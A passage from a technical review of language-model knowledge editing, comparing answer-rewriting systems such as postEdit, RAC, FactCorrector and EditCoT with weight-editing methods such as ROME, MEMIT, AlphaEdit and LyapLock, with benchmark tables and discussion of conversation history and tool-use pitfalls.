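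postEdit's lead on rephrased questions seems to come from deciding scope rather than from rewriting. With a SERAC-style cutoff in place of the editor's judgement, postEdit scored only 85.2 on rephrased CounterFact questions, slightly below SERAC's 87.3. SERAC might therefore close much of the gap with a better way of deciding which questions an edit affects. It would still lose the original wording.

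### Other base models and another dataset

postEdit's lead over IKE and SERAC held without retraining on zsRE and on answers from PaLM 2 and LLaMA2-70B-chat, while the other two methods' scores varied more from one setting to another.

IKE's scores fell sharply on LLaMA2-70B-chat because that model often refused to apply the edit. postEdit's editor also comes from the LLaMA 2 family, but its training examples presumably taught it to make edits that introduce false facts. A firm that prompts a general-purpose model to act as the editor could run into the same refusals.

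These tests cover new facts, new wording and new base models, but not a new kind of task, since both zsRE and CounterFact consist of short questions about a single fact. zsRE is also easier in one respect, because its out-of-scope questions in these tests are random. Success on zsRE after training on CounterFact is weak evidence of how the editor would handle a page of advice or a technical explanation.

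### Limits of the postEdit evidence

The choice of test questions probably favours postEdit. Song and colleagues required the old object in every in-scope answer and kept only out-of-scope questions that ChatGPT had answered without error. This makes it easy to attribute any change to the editing method. But in ordinary use, a base model may output a third object, two possible objects, or "I don't know". IKE and SERAC don't use the original answer, so such replies wouldn't affect them much, but postEdit would have to add the new fact to an answer that has no old object to replace.

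The answers were also usually only a sentence or two long, so they contained little text that depended on the changed fact and little other text that a rewrite could damage. Each question tested a single edit, and the main results come from a memory that held one edit at a time.

All three base models date from 2023. Newer models often write longer answers, which would give the editor more text to check. Their answers may also already reflect some of the true updates, and the editor would have to leave those answers unchanged even though the questions are in scope.

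Song and colleagues' experiment does not compare rewriting with weight editing. They could not have edited ChatGPT's weights, but LLaMA2-70B-chat's weights are open, so they could in principle have made the comparison on that model. Their results therefore can't show whether rewriting is more accurate than ROME or MEMIT, or how much more of an answer it keeps.

The experiments also include no separate scores for fluency or for consistency within an answer, and the high retention scores are only indirect evidence of fluency.

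Little independent work has followed up on postEdit, so nearly all the direct evidence comes from the team that built it. The most useful replication would use current models and longer answers that weren't chosen for containing the old fact, and it would compare postEdit with find-and-replace.

### Correcting biographies with RAC

Li and Flanigan tested RAC, which corrects an answer statement by statement, on biographies that the base model wrote either without the retrieved documents or with them in its prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). The scores below, from the October 2024 version of the paper, are the percentage of statements that agree with the person's Wikipedia article. Each corrected score is the best of several variants, some of which used GPT-3.5 to correct another model's answers.

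| Base model | Own knowledge | Then corrected | Documents in prompt | Then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |

Correction helped a great deal when the model had written from its own knowledge, but giving it the documents beforehand worked better still. This favours in-context methods such as IKE when the base model's answers follow the documents it is given and the user doesn't mind sharing them. The comparison gives prompting an advantage, though, because a model with the documents can write about facts they contain, while a corrector has to deal with whatever statements are already in the text.

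Better evidence hardly improved the correction. When Li and Flanigan replaced the search results with the dataset's own reference texts, GPT-3.5's corrected score rose only from 88.2 to 88.4. GPT-3.5 scored 97.6 when it had the same texts in its prompt before writing. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the correcting and revising, not the search. postEdit also gets the right fact, from its edit memory, and must still apply it properly, though it has only one fact to apply rather than the dozens in a biography.

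Li and Flanigan's results also show when it helps to check statements before correcting them. With documents in the prompt, most of Llama 2's statements were already right. Correcting all of them anyway cut its score from 90.2 to 81.4, while correcting only those that failed a check gave 90.7. When Llama 2 wrote from its own knowledge, correcting everything raised the score from 48.7 to 79.8, but checking first raised it only to 50.4 because the check missed too many errors. GPT-3.5 checked more accurately and scored almost the same either way in that setting, with 88.0 with the check and 88.2 without it.

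Knowledge editing resembles the setting in which most statements are already right, because a single edit leaves most of an answer unchanged. A system that rewrites every sentence can therefore introduce many more errors than it can correct.

These scores measure only whether the remaining statements are true, so a corrector can raise them by deleting doubtful material. Li and Flanigan read some examples and found that correction removed the errors from biographies written without documents, but information was still missing.

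With RAC, generating and correcting an answer took 3.9 times as long as generating it alone. Two earlier systems, RARR and EVER, took 70 and 98 times as long. EVER scored higher than RAC, though, with 93.3 against 88.2 on answers GPT-3.5 wrote from its own knowledge. postEdit should add less delay than any of these systems because it searches once and rewrites once.

Li and Flanigan's November 2025 version adds GPT-4o as a base model and LongFact, a dataset of questions that call for long, detailed answers. In the abstract, they report improvements of up to 30% over the base models across the three datasets.

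### Correcting explanations with FactCorrector

FactCorrector (Carnerero-Cano et al., July 2026) searches for evidence on each statement in an answer separately. It builds a graph of which passages support or contradict each statement and uses the graph to judge which statements are false. A model then rewrites the answer using the passages connected to the false statements. The system repeats this process until the share of supported statements reaches a set level or stops rising.

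Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also built VELI5, a benchmark of 17,522 answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half are the forum's highest-voted answers, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. VELI5's corrections are useful for training, but they are not an independent answer key because FactCorrector wrote them.

The next table gives the average share of supported statements in 200 VELI5 answers, before and after correction. The "own knowledge" column shows the results of prompting the model to correct the answers without any documents.

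| Correcting model | Before | Own knowledge | RAC | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.82 for the last figure.) FactCorrector raised the share by about 0.21 on average, compared with 0.17 for the prompt without documents and 0.16 for RAC. The prompt without documents came within 0.02 of FactCorrector or beat it on three of the four models. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar forum posts in training.

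That explanation limits how far the VELI5 results apply to knowledge editing, where the new fact is usually missing from what the model has learned or contradicts it. Prompting without documents was much less reliable on 183 biographies, where it cut gpt-oss-120b's share of supported statements from 0.56 to 0.33, while FactCorrector raised that share from 0.56 to 0.75.

The scores probably overstate how well FactCorrector works, because the part that decides what to correct is based on the same tool that measured the results. The human review was more mixed, with FactCorrector fully preserving only 61% of the true statements. The share of supported statements doesn't reveal such losses if other true statements replace the lost ones. These losses would be serious for postEdit, because keeping the rest of the answer is half of its task.

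As with RAC, correction did little for answers that were already good. FactCorrector's gains were close to zero on 200 answers to history questions, in which at least about 89% of statements already had support. Most of the competing correctors' rewrites were slightly less accurate than the originals.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' trained editor, which corrects an answer in one call, also transferred poorly to new data. Its relative gain in supported statements was at least 0.08 on VELI5, the source of its training data, but only between −0.04 and 0.05 on biographies. postEdit's editor did much better on new data, perhaps because it always receives the fact it has to apply. A single-call corrector apparently has to rely much more on its training.

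### Editing a summary several times

Repeated editing could catch dependent spans that the first pass misses. Lee and colleagues tested it on news summaries. In their system, a language model rates how well a summary agrees with its article from 1 to 5, edits any summary rated below 5, and rates the new version in a fresh session, for up to five rounds. Most summaries reached a 5 within four rounds, and Lee and colleagues report an improvement of about 50% between the first round and the last.

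Their example of a success shows that repeated editing can replace the original wording. The summary stated that Leyton Orient had been relegated from the National League after losing to Dagenham & Redbridge. Dagenham & Redbridge had actually lost to Leyton Orient and been relegated to the National League, so swapping the two names and changing "from" to "to" would have fixed the summary. The first edit wrongly made Dagenham & Redbridge the winners. After four rounds the result was correct, but the summary was an entirely new sentence with an added detail about two goals that had briefly given the losing side hope.

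In another case, repeated editing made a summary worse. The original described a bill in Russia's lower house of parliament about issuing new passports to citizens, and human annotators had marked only the word "parliament" as wrong. The model changed a different part and introduced an irrelevant "brown threat". Its attempts to repair the new text in the next two rounds drifted further into the details of passports for Ukrainians. An automatic measure of agreement with the article fell from 3.86 after the first round to 1.53 after the third, when the model rated the summary fully faithful and stopped.

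Each round in this system uses only the article and the latest summary, so nothing keeps the text close to the original. If postEdit made a second pass, its editor could receive both the original answer and the first rewrite, and a separate check could compare the two. The model that decides when to stop would still need to be reliable. Human judges found factual errors in 89 of 292 summaries that GPT-4 had edited using the most successful of the three prompts tested.

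Repeated editing by a model can change a text less than human correction does. On a dataset with human corrections, Llama 3.3 70B's final summaries had a word overlap of 0.82 with the originals, compared with 0.76 for the human corrections. On another dataset, the same model's overlap was only 0.64. How much of the original wording survives therefore depends heavily on the text and its errors, as well as on the editor.

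Lee and colleagues also collected direct ratings of fluency, which Song and colleagues' experiment lacks. When GPT-4 edited 100 summaries, their average fluency rating rose from 3.57 to 3.77 and their average coherence rating from 3.22 to 3.68. Correcting facts therefore doesn't have to make prose worse, but GPT-4 writes much better than the older systems that had produced the summaries. In postEdit, a small editor changes the prose of a larger model, so it can improve the writing less and damage it more.

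## Answers that reason from the fact, and later turns of a conversation

postEdit's editor can sometimes update a detail that follows from the changed fact, as when it replaced England with Spain in the answer about I Am Kloot. That answer also contained Manchester, the old object, which gave the editor somewhere to start. When the base model has worked out its answer from the old fact, the answer may not mention that fact at all.

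### When the old fact is missing from the answer

In an invented example, the edit memory records that Penhallow Foods has moved its head office from Leeds to York. A user asks, "What is the main river in the city where Penhallow Foods has its head office?" The base model answers, "The River Aire," which is right for Leeds, but the answer should now be the River Ouse. The base model's answer doesn't mention Leeds, so a find-and-replace of "Leeds" with "York" would leave it unchanged. The same problem would arise if the user asked whether the head office is in West Yorkshire and the model answered only "Yes."

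postEdit's retriever would probably find the right edit, because the question names the company. The editor would then have to infer that the Aire came from Leeds, and know which river runs through York. In effect, it would have to answer the question itself. Its training questions each asked for a single fact, so it would have had no practice at this.

Song and colleagues' word search wouldn't reveal the failure. "The River Aire" and "The River Ouse" both score 0.5, because neither contains "Leeds" or "York".

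### Editing the chain of thought

The missing link is an intermediate step, "Penhallow Foods has its head office in Leeds", which the base model can write down if asked. Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, built EditCoT on this idea and presented it at the EMNLP conference in 2025. It edits the model's chain of thought and then has the model answer again. For the Penhallow question, it would work like this:

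1. The base model answers the question directly with "The River Aire". It then writes a chain of thought leading to that answer: "Penhallow Foods has its head office in Leeds. The main river in Leeds is the Aire."
2. The system searches the edit memory using the steps of the chain. If the memory pairs old facts with new ones, it searches the old facts, which should resemble the model's outdated steps, and takes the new fact from the matching pair. Here it finds the move to York.
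3. The base model classifies the new fact as contradicting the chain, supporting it or having nothing to do with it.
4. If there is a contradiction, a separate editor model receives the question, the chain and the new fact, and writes a new chain: "Penhallow Foods has its head office in York. The main river in York is the Ouse."
5. The system searches again with the new chain. It repeats the process, applying one edit per round, until it finds no more conflicts or reaches a limit.
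6. The base model answers the question again, this time from the final chain.

The repeated search matters because one edit can make another relevant. If the memory also contained an edit about York, a search based on the original chain, which mentions only Leeds, would not have found it.

EditCoT has the base model write a new answer from an edited chain of thought, so it loses two advantages of rewriting only the finished answer. First, a firm using another company's model can't keep the new fact private, because the base model is given it during the conflict check and again in the edited chain. Second, little of the original wording is likely to survive, because the model writes the final answer afresh and is prompted to make it as concise as possible.

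The base model may also fail to use the new fact. In one of Wang, Su and colleagues' examples, two earlier systems found an edit that made Maurice Maeterlinck the author of Harry Potter but did not apply it. EditCoT's final prompt therefore instructs the base model to rely on the new chain instead of its own knowledge, and not to analyse whether the reasoning is correct.

A variant of EditCoT could keep more of the benefits of rewriting. EditCoT's editor already writes "Ouse" in the new chain, so it could also use that chain to change "Aire" to "Ouse" in the original answer. If another local model did the conflict check, the base model would never receive the edit. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

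### Training pairs from conflicting chains

To train the editor, Wang, Su and colleagues needed pairs of chains that differed because of one fact. They made these pairs from 14,810 questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often require several Wikipedia articles to answer. They used only the questions, not the dataset's answers.

For each question, the model first wrote a chain and an answer with five relevant Wikipedia paragraphs in its prompt. It then tried again without the paragraphs, starting from different points in that chain and relying on its own knowledge from there on. A four-step chain, for example, produced four alternative chains, one starting from the beginning and the others from after the first, second and third steps.

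An alternative chain became a training example if its first new step conflicted with the corresponding step in the Wikipedia-based chain and the two chains' final answers conflicted. The editor was given the question, the alternative chain and the new fact, which was the conflicting Wikipedia-based step rewritten as a plain statement. It was trained to output the Wikipedia-based chain. This assumes the two chains usually differ over only one fact. If they differed over two, the editor would be trained to make a change that the new fact didn't explain.

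This process yielded 459 examples with Llama-3-8B and 316 with Qwen2.5-14B. Each model generated the data for its own editor, so the method didn't need a stronger model such as GPT-4. Wang, Su and colleagues trained each editor on 80% of its examples, in a single pass. Training Qwen's editor on only 50 examples gave 39.0% accuracy on a sample of 300 questions, compared with 40.3% for the full set.

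postEdit used 30,000 examples, but its editor also had to learn when to leave an answer alone. In EditCoT, the conflict check makes that decision. Removing the check cut accuracy on the same kind of sample from 40.3% to 32.3% with Llama and 33.0% with Qwen. Replacing the trained editor with the untrained base model cut it further, to 29.7% and 26.7%.

### How well EditCoT works

Wang, Su and colleagues tested EditCoT on three datasets. MQuAKE-CF-3k has 3,000 items that require several steps of reasoning, and one to four false edits affect each item. DUNE states its edits in ordinary language, and LeKUBE covers changes in Chinese law. The table compares EditCoT's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the best competing method in each test.

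| Test | EditCoT, Llama-3-8B | Best other method | EditCoT, Qwen2.5-14B | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF-3k | 35.4 | 54.1 | 34.2 | 26.9 |
| DUNE, arithmetic | 90.7 | 84.0 | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| DUNE, science | 85.0 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| DUNE, new information | 91.3 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 96.8 |
| LeKUBE, legal scenarios | – | – | 58.3 | 47.2 |
| LeKUBE, changes in statute | – | – | 69.5 | 69.2 |

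Apart from EditCoT, the best method on MQuAKE was RAE, which links facts into a graph and can also draw on Wikipedia. RAE only works with facts that fit into such a graph, so it couldn't run on DUNE or LeKUBE. EditCoT works with more kinds of edit, but its lead in several of these tests is tiny. DUNE also separates methods less clearly than MQuAKE. With Llama, ROME scored over 80% on DUNE's arithmetic and science questions but only 4.0% on MQuAKE.

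The MQuAKE scores overstate how often a user, who normally asks a question only once, would get a correct answer. Each item has three phrasings of its question, and the item counts as right if the model answers any of them correctly. If no item had more than one right answer, EditCoT's score of 35.4% would mean that it got 11.8% of the individual questions right. If success on each phrasing were equally likely and independent, the figure would be about 13.6%. The true figure is probably higher, since a model that can answer one phrasing can often answer another.

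With GPT-4o as the base model and the Llama editor, EditCoT scored 45.0% on 300 MQuAKE questions, while RAE scored 59.7%. Wang, Su and colleagues compare the 45.0% with the 35.4% EditCoT scored with Llama as the base model on the full dataset, and conclude that EditCoT benefits from a stronger base model. But with Llama, it scored 40.3% on a 300-question sample in their other experiments. If the sample was the same, the stronger model added less than five points.

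Many failures start in the model's original reasoning chain. In one example, the question was where the sport played by the football club NK Nafta Lendava originated, and the edit changed football's origin from England to Hong Kong. The base model's chain gave the club's location, Slovenia, but not football's origin, so the search found nothing to correct. Wang, Su and colleagues found such errors more common than failures of the search and conflict check together, which occurred in about one or two of the 200 cases they inspected.

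In one of those rarer cases, the loop undid a correct change to the answer. An edit had changed John Farrell's employer from the Boston Red Sox to FC Groningen, and the question was about the sport associated with his employer. The first round correctly changed baseball to football. The next search returned an unrelated edit that made baseball the sport of another club, AGOVV Apeldoorn. The base model treated this as a conflict, and the editor changed Farrell's employer to Apeldoorn and the sport back to baseball.

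EditCoT also changes some answers that no edit should affect. On DUNE questions outside the edits' scope, Llama's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.7%. This was the smallest drop among the four editing methods in that test, but postEdit's retain signal is meant to prevent any drop.

### Later systems

Guo, Sun and colleagues, in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), tried to stop an error in one reasoning step from affecting later steps. In their example, a system answers "Mozart" when asked who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. It then retrieves a fact about the author of *The Little Prince*, wrongly treats it as conflicting with that answer, and gives Saint-Exupéry's nationality.

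Tree of Editing explores several lines of reasoning at once. At each point, it proposes up to three sub-questions and continues with the two most promising. A separate entailment model checks for conflicts, because the base model tends to be biased towards facts that match its memory. With Llama-3-8B, Tree of Editing scored 53.1% on MQuAKE, compared with 35.4% for EditCoT. On new, longer versions of the questions, the scores fell to 27.9% and 16.0% respectively, so both systems remain unreliable when the wording changes.

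*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoT2Edit, which uses no separate editor. It trains the base model to reason from a retrieved fact and answer in a single response. Training starts with about 2,000 worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning on a larger set that includes about 10,000 synthetic examples. The model can then use new facts without further training.

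Fu and colleagues report that CoT2Edit, with Llama-3-8B, scores 92.0% on MQuAKE's multi-step questions, compared with 78.7% for EditCoT. They also report that it took less than half of EditCoT's running time in a test on zsRE. The 78.7% is more than twice the score in EditCoT's own paper, so the tests clearly differ. Fu and colleagues' measure conditions the answer on the supporting facts, which probably removes much of the difficulty of finding them. CoT2Edit also had the advantage of training on MQuAKE's first 2,000 items, although they removed overlapping facts from the test set.

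CoT2Edit is further from rewriting than EditCoT because it changes the base model's weights once. A firm therefore can't use it with a model that it can access only through text. The training also appears to have side effects. On unrelated zsRE questions, CoT2Edit scored 73.1% with Llama, while EditCoT and an untrained version of CoT2Edit both scored 100%.

### Choosing the conversation history

A chatbot usually receives the earlier questions and answers again with each new question. If an editor has changed one of those answers, the system has to send either the original or the rewritten version. Song and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results don't show which version to send.

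Suppose a user asks where Penhallow Foods has its head office. The base model answers Leeds, the editor changes this to York, and the user then asks, "What is the main river there?"

If the history contains the original answer, "Leeds", the base model answers "The River Aire." postEdit's retriever searches with the new question, which names neither the company nor a city, so it will probably miss the edit. The user would then have been told that the head office is in York and that the river there is the Aire. If the user asks, "Why did you say York?", the base model may reply that it said Leeds, because its history contains that answer.

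Follow-up questions like this are common. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that only 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations were self-contained. A system could rewrite each follow-up as a complete question before searching, and keep checking later answers against the edits it has already used. That should retrieve the edit about the move to York, but the editor would still have to work out which river to name.

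If the history contains the rewritten answer, the base model receives "York" and can infer the Ouse by itself. But this also sends the new fact to the model's owner, so the fact stays private for only one turn. The rewritten answer acts as an in-context edit with no instruction to treat it as true. If the base model assigns Leeds a high probability, it may reply, "Sorry, the head office is in Leeds, not York." An editor that only replaced "Leeds" with "York" would produce "in York, not York". A correct rewrite would also have to remove the apology.

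The editor's own mistakes also become part of the conversation. postEdit's answer about Howard Glacier placed it in northern Europe, which the edit didn't support. If the user then asked which country it was in, the base model might name a Nordic one. Huang and colleagues observed that errors in a model's earlier answers can spread to later turns, a problem they call context pollution.

They also found that replacing all earlier answers with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full history, while using about an eighth of the context. A system could therefore summarise the edited answer without naming a city, for example as "The assistant gave the location of Penhallow Foods' head office." This would keep the fact private and avoid a dispute over what the assistant said. But the base model would still answer the follow-up from its own memory, probably with the Aire.

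### How models treat altered answers

No study appears to have compared original and rewritten conversation histories after a knowledge edit. The closest evidence comes from experiments that altered models' text for other reasons.

Models tend to keep an earlier answer when it is shown to them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice and let it choose again. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was shown and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden.

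A model doesn't always stick to an answer presented as its own. In a much easier task, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. A rewritten answer is therefore probably safest when the base model doesn't strongly favor any answer, as with a private firm's new address, and less safe when it strongly favors the old fact. However, unlike an ordinary follow-up question, these prompts explicitly invited the model to reconsider.

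Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly how models respond to text inserted as if they had written it. They asked models for simple preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejected. In one version, they inserted a complete earlier answer and then asked for a final choice. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted answer as not its own in 28% of these cases.

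When asked directly whether someone had tampered with its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on the type, and never flagged its genuine text. In another test, models were simply asked to continue a conversation in which one turn had been replaced, and they almost never remarked on the change. A base model is therefore more likely to return to the old fact without comment than to disown the rewritten answer. But the 28% is for preferences, and the rate for facts could be quite different.

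A model that does comment on something odd in its answer may explain it wrongly. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word as 19 open-weight models wrote their answers. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned a substitution. When models did comment on the strange word, they tended to call it a typo, a joke or the user's mistake. Replacing "the" is a far cruder change than a good rewrite, but the result suggests that a base model asked to explain a rewritten answer might invent a reason for it.

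Even an unnoticed change may affect what the model writes next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a chat model spreads probability over possible next tokens. All five models they compared were more certain of the next token when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers. Part of the difference came from how unexpected the latest token was. Changing one word probably has a smaller effect, because most of the original text remains, but "York" may still be unexpected to a model that had written "Leeds".

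*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes Turn Surgery, a method that changes one of the assistant's turns at a time and replays the user's recorded messages. Researchers could use it to test the choice of history by running the same conversation with the original answer and again with the rewritten one, then counting how often later answers contradict the edit. Some of the replayed questions would need to depend on the edited fact without naming it, like the one about the river.

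### Actions taken on the old fact

Rewriting can do more harm when the base model uses tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a train to a meeting at Penhallow Foods' head office. The base model buys a ticket to Leeds and reports, "I've booked you a seat on the 9:15 to Leeds." postEdit retrieves the fact that the office has moved to York, and its editor changes "Leeds" to "York". The user now has a ticket to Leeds and a message saying it goes to York. The original message would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake.

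This rewrite would probably score almost perfectly on Song and colleagues' measures. But the sentence describes a booking the model had already made, and the edit doesn't change that booking. A better answer would be "I booked a ticket to Leeds, but the head office is now in York." postEdit's editor is unlikely to write this, because the rewrites it was trained on never mention the old object.

The system therefore has to correct the action before it happens. A tool call is also text, so an editor could change the destination before the request reaches the booking service. This might be enough for a single call.

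Rewriting is harder when one action builds on another. The base model may already have looked up trains to Leeds and chosen a hotel near the station there. Replacing the city's name in those results would produce false timetables and a hotel that doesn't exist in York, so the model has to search again. If the editor changes only the new request, the base model's context will contain a request for Leeds followed by results for York, and the model may treat this as an error and repeat the request.

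EditCoT could correct the plan before the first tool call if the base model wrote its reasoning first. But Wang, Su and colleagues tested it only on question answering, where the base model writes its reasoning after giving an answer. For tasks with tools, putting the relevant facts in the prompt before the model starts is probably safer, even though this reveals them to the model's owner. If the facts have to stay private, the system could check each proposed action against the edit memory and pause any that conflicts with an edit, so that a person can decide before the assistant spends money or sends a message.

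## Choosing between rewriting answers and editing weights

A weight edit changes the model once, whereas rewriting adds work to every answer. Weight editing best suits a firm that runs its own copy of an open model and needs to change a few facts. ROME and MEMIT alter existing weights, so the edited model runs at its usual speed and needs no second model. It also doesn't have to search a memory of edits, so no retriever can miss the edit. Any copy of the edited weights contains the new fact, including one on a phone or an offline machine.

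A weight edit also takes effect before the model writes anything. If an edit successfully taught the model that Penhallow Foods had moved to York, the model could use that fact to name the River Ouse or book a train to York. Rewriting changes an answer only after the model has written it, so the model can't use the new fact while producing the answer. However, rewriting works on black-box models and can't damage the base model. The choice therefore depends largely on how much damage weight edits do and how well the edited model can use the new fact.

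### Damage from repeated edits

A single weight edit often does little harm. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. Single ROME edits raised Llama 3.2's perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.59, but they raised that of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, from 17.8 to 44.5. In extreme cases a ROME edit pushed perplexity above a million, so even a single edit needs a check afterwards.

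Facts keep changing, so a firm would usually have to edit the same model many times. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, then had the models answer freely. The edits supplied answers to questions the unedited models had got wrong. The table gives averages over Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3.

| Method | New answers correct | Unrelated answers preserved |
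|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 100% |
| FT-M | 40.5% | 9.3% |

WISE and GRACE store their edits in components added to the model, and FT-M is a form of finetuning. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but hardly ever gave the new ones. FT-M learned the most new answers but lost most of the unrelated ones. A sixth method, MEND, scored zero on both measures. The six methods averaged 9.3% for new answers and 21.3% for unrelated ones.

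MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but fewer than 30% of the new answers were still correct. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used it to edit Llama 3 in five batches of 20. Each new batch disrupted the facts from earlier ones, and later batches were less effective.

The edited models also tended to keep writing after they had given an answer. After single ROME edits, a judging model accepted 95.4% of Llama 3's answers when the researchers cut them off at the length of the correct answer, but only 47.8% when the answers ran until the model stopped on its own. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over.

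### Newer methods that last longer

AlphaEdit wasn't in those tests, and several later methods aim specifically at long series of edits. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, watch how far the model's stored facts have drifted and protect them more strongly once the drift passes a limit. At each step, LyapLock minimises

V·E + aZ·P

where E is the error on new and earlier edits, P is the error on the facts to preserve, and V and a are constants. Z grows for as long as P stays above its limit, so the next edit has to do more to protect old facts.

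The table below gives fluency scores for Llama 3 8B after edits from CounterFact in batches of 100. Fluency here is an entropy measure that detects repetition. The unedited model scored 635. The results for 2,000 edits come from Fang and colleagues, and those for 10,000 come from the LyapLock experiments.

| Method | 2,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 449 | 505 |
| MEMIT | 437 | 499 |
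| AlphaEdit | 622 | 421 |
| LyapLock | – | 617 |

AlphaEdit's output was nearly intact after 2,000 edits but had broken down by 10,000. LyapLock's output degraded little. ROME and MEMIT scored higher after 10,000 edits, but varied nonsense also scores well, so the higher scores don't mean these models had recovered. After 10,000 edits from zsRE, MEMIT got none of the new facts right.

LyapLock also kept Llama 3's scores on general language tests stable through 20,000 edits, whereas with every competing method they had fallen to almost zero by 10,000. But it changed neighbouring facts it should have left alone, and the specificity score, which covers those facts, fell from 89.7% to 69.0%. Its advantage depends on the model. On GPT-2 XL, its fluency score was 577, slightly below AlphaEdit's 583.

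Other recent methods also withstand thousands of edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports a method that avoided collapse through 20,877 CounterFact edits, while models edited with earlier methods fell to near zero on general language tasks within about 4,000. *HiEdit* (2026) reports usable output after 20,000 zsRE edits, where competing methods often lost the earlier edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that its own method, StableEdit, keeps general performance close to the unedited model's, and that RLEdit and UltraEdit largely do too. Collapse after a few thousand edits is therefore a fault of particular methods, and a firm can now avoid it.

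Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer an explanation for the collapse. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, but a single batch of 10,000 edits worked. They derived upper limits on how large the edited weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that don't account for earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect them. It doesn't grow for batch editing.

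They then derived a way to add edits one at a time and end up with the same weights as a batch. Their formula simplifies to

W′ = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where W is the current matrix, k and v are the new fact's key and value, and λ sets how much weight the edits get. The matrix A combines the keys of the preserved facts with the keys of every edit so far, including the new one. The bracket is the gap between the output that the edit needs and the output that the current weights give. Rounding errors can build up over many steps, so in practice the match with batch editing is approximate. A firm that keeps the original weights and a list of its edits has a simpler option, which is to start again from the original and apply the whole list as one batch.

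These replies don't fully answer *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The CounterFact success rates for LyapLock and AlphaEdit come from comparing the probabilities of two objects, and that kind of test had made the older methods look far better than they were. Nobody appears to have tested LyapLock on 1,000 edits under the stricter conditions. Until someone does, the evidence shows that newer methods keep the model working, but not how often a user would get the new fact in a complete answer.

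Rewriting leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so even a large number of edits can't degrade it. However, as edits accumulate, the retriever has more chances to pick the wrong one. Each such error affects one answer, and a better filter can reduce these errors without changing the model.

### Whether the edited model can use the new fact

A model can repeat a new fact without being able to do much else with it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding "not" to the prompt. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should answer "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but not after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

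Each of nine methods was used to apply 2,000 edits. The results below show how often Llama 3 gave the edit's new object after being edited with AlphaEdit.

| Dataset | After "is" | After "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (multiple-edit version) | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

In a second test, the models had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. Qwen2.5 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new object for 86.0% of the CounterFact edits but judged only 31.2% of the matching statements correctly.

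Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that such edits create a shortcut from the subject to the new object and largely bypass the words in between. When they reversed the experiment and edited in "is not English", the models still tended to answer "English" after "is". The results support this explanation, but the failure is less widespread than the paper claims. On WikiCounterfact with Llama 3, all nine methods gave the new object after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases. Unedited language models also handle negation badly, so the edits may not cause every error.

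True-or-false questions could also be difficult for postEdit. If the base model replies "No, her mother tongue was French", the editor has to change both the "No" to "Yes" and the language. Song and colleagues' scores on short factual questions don't show whether it would make both changes.

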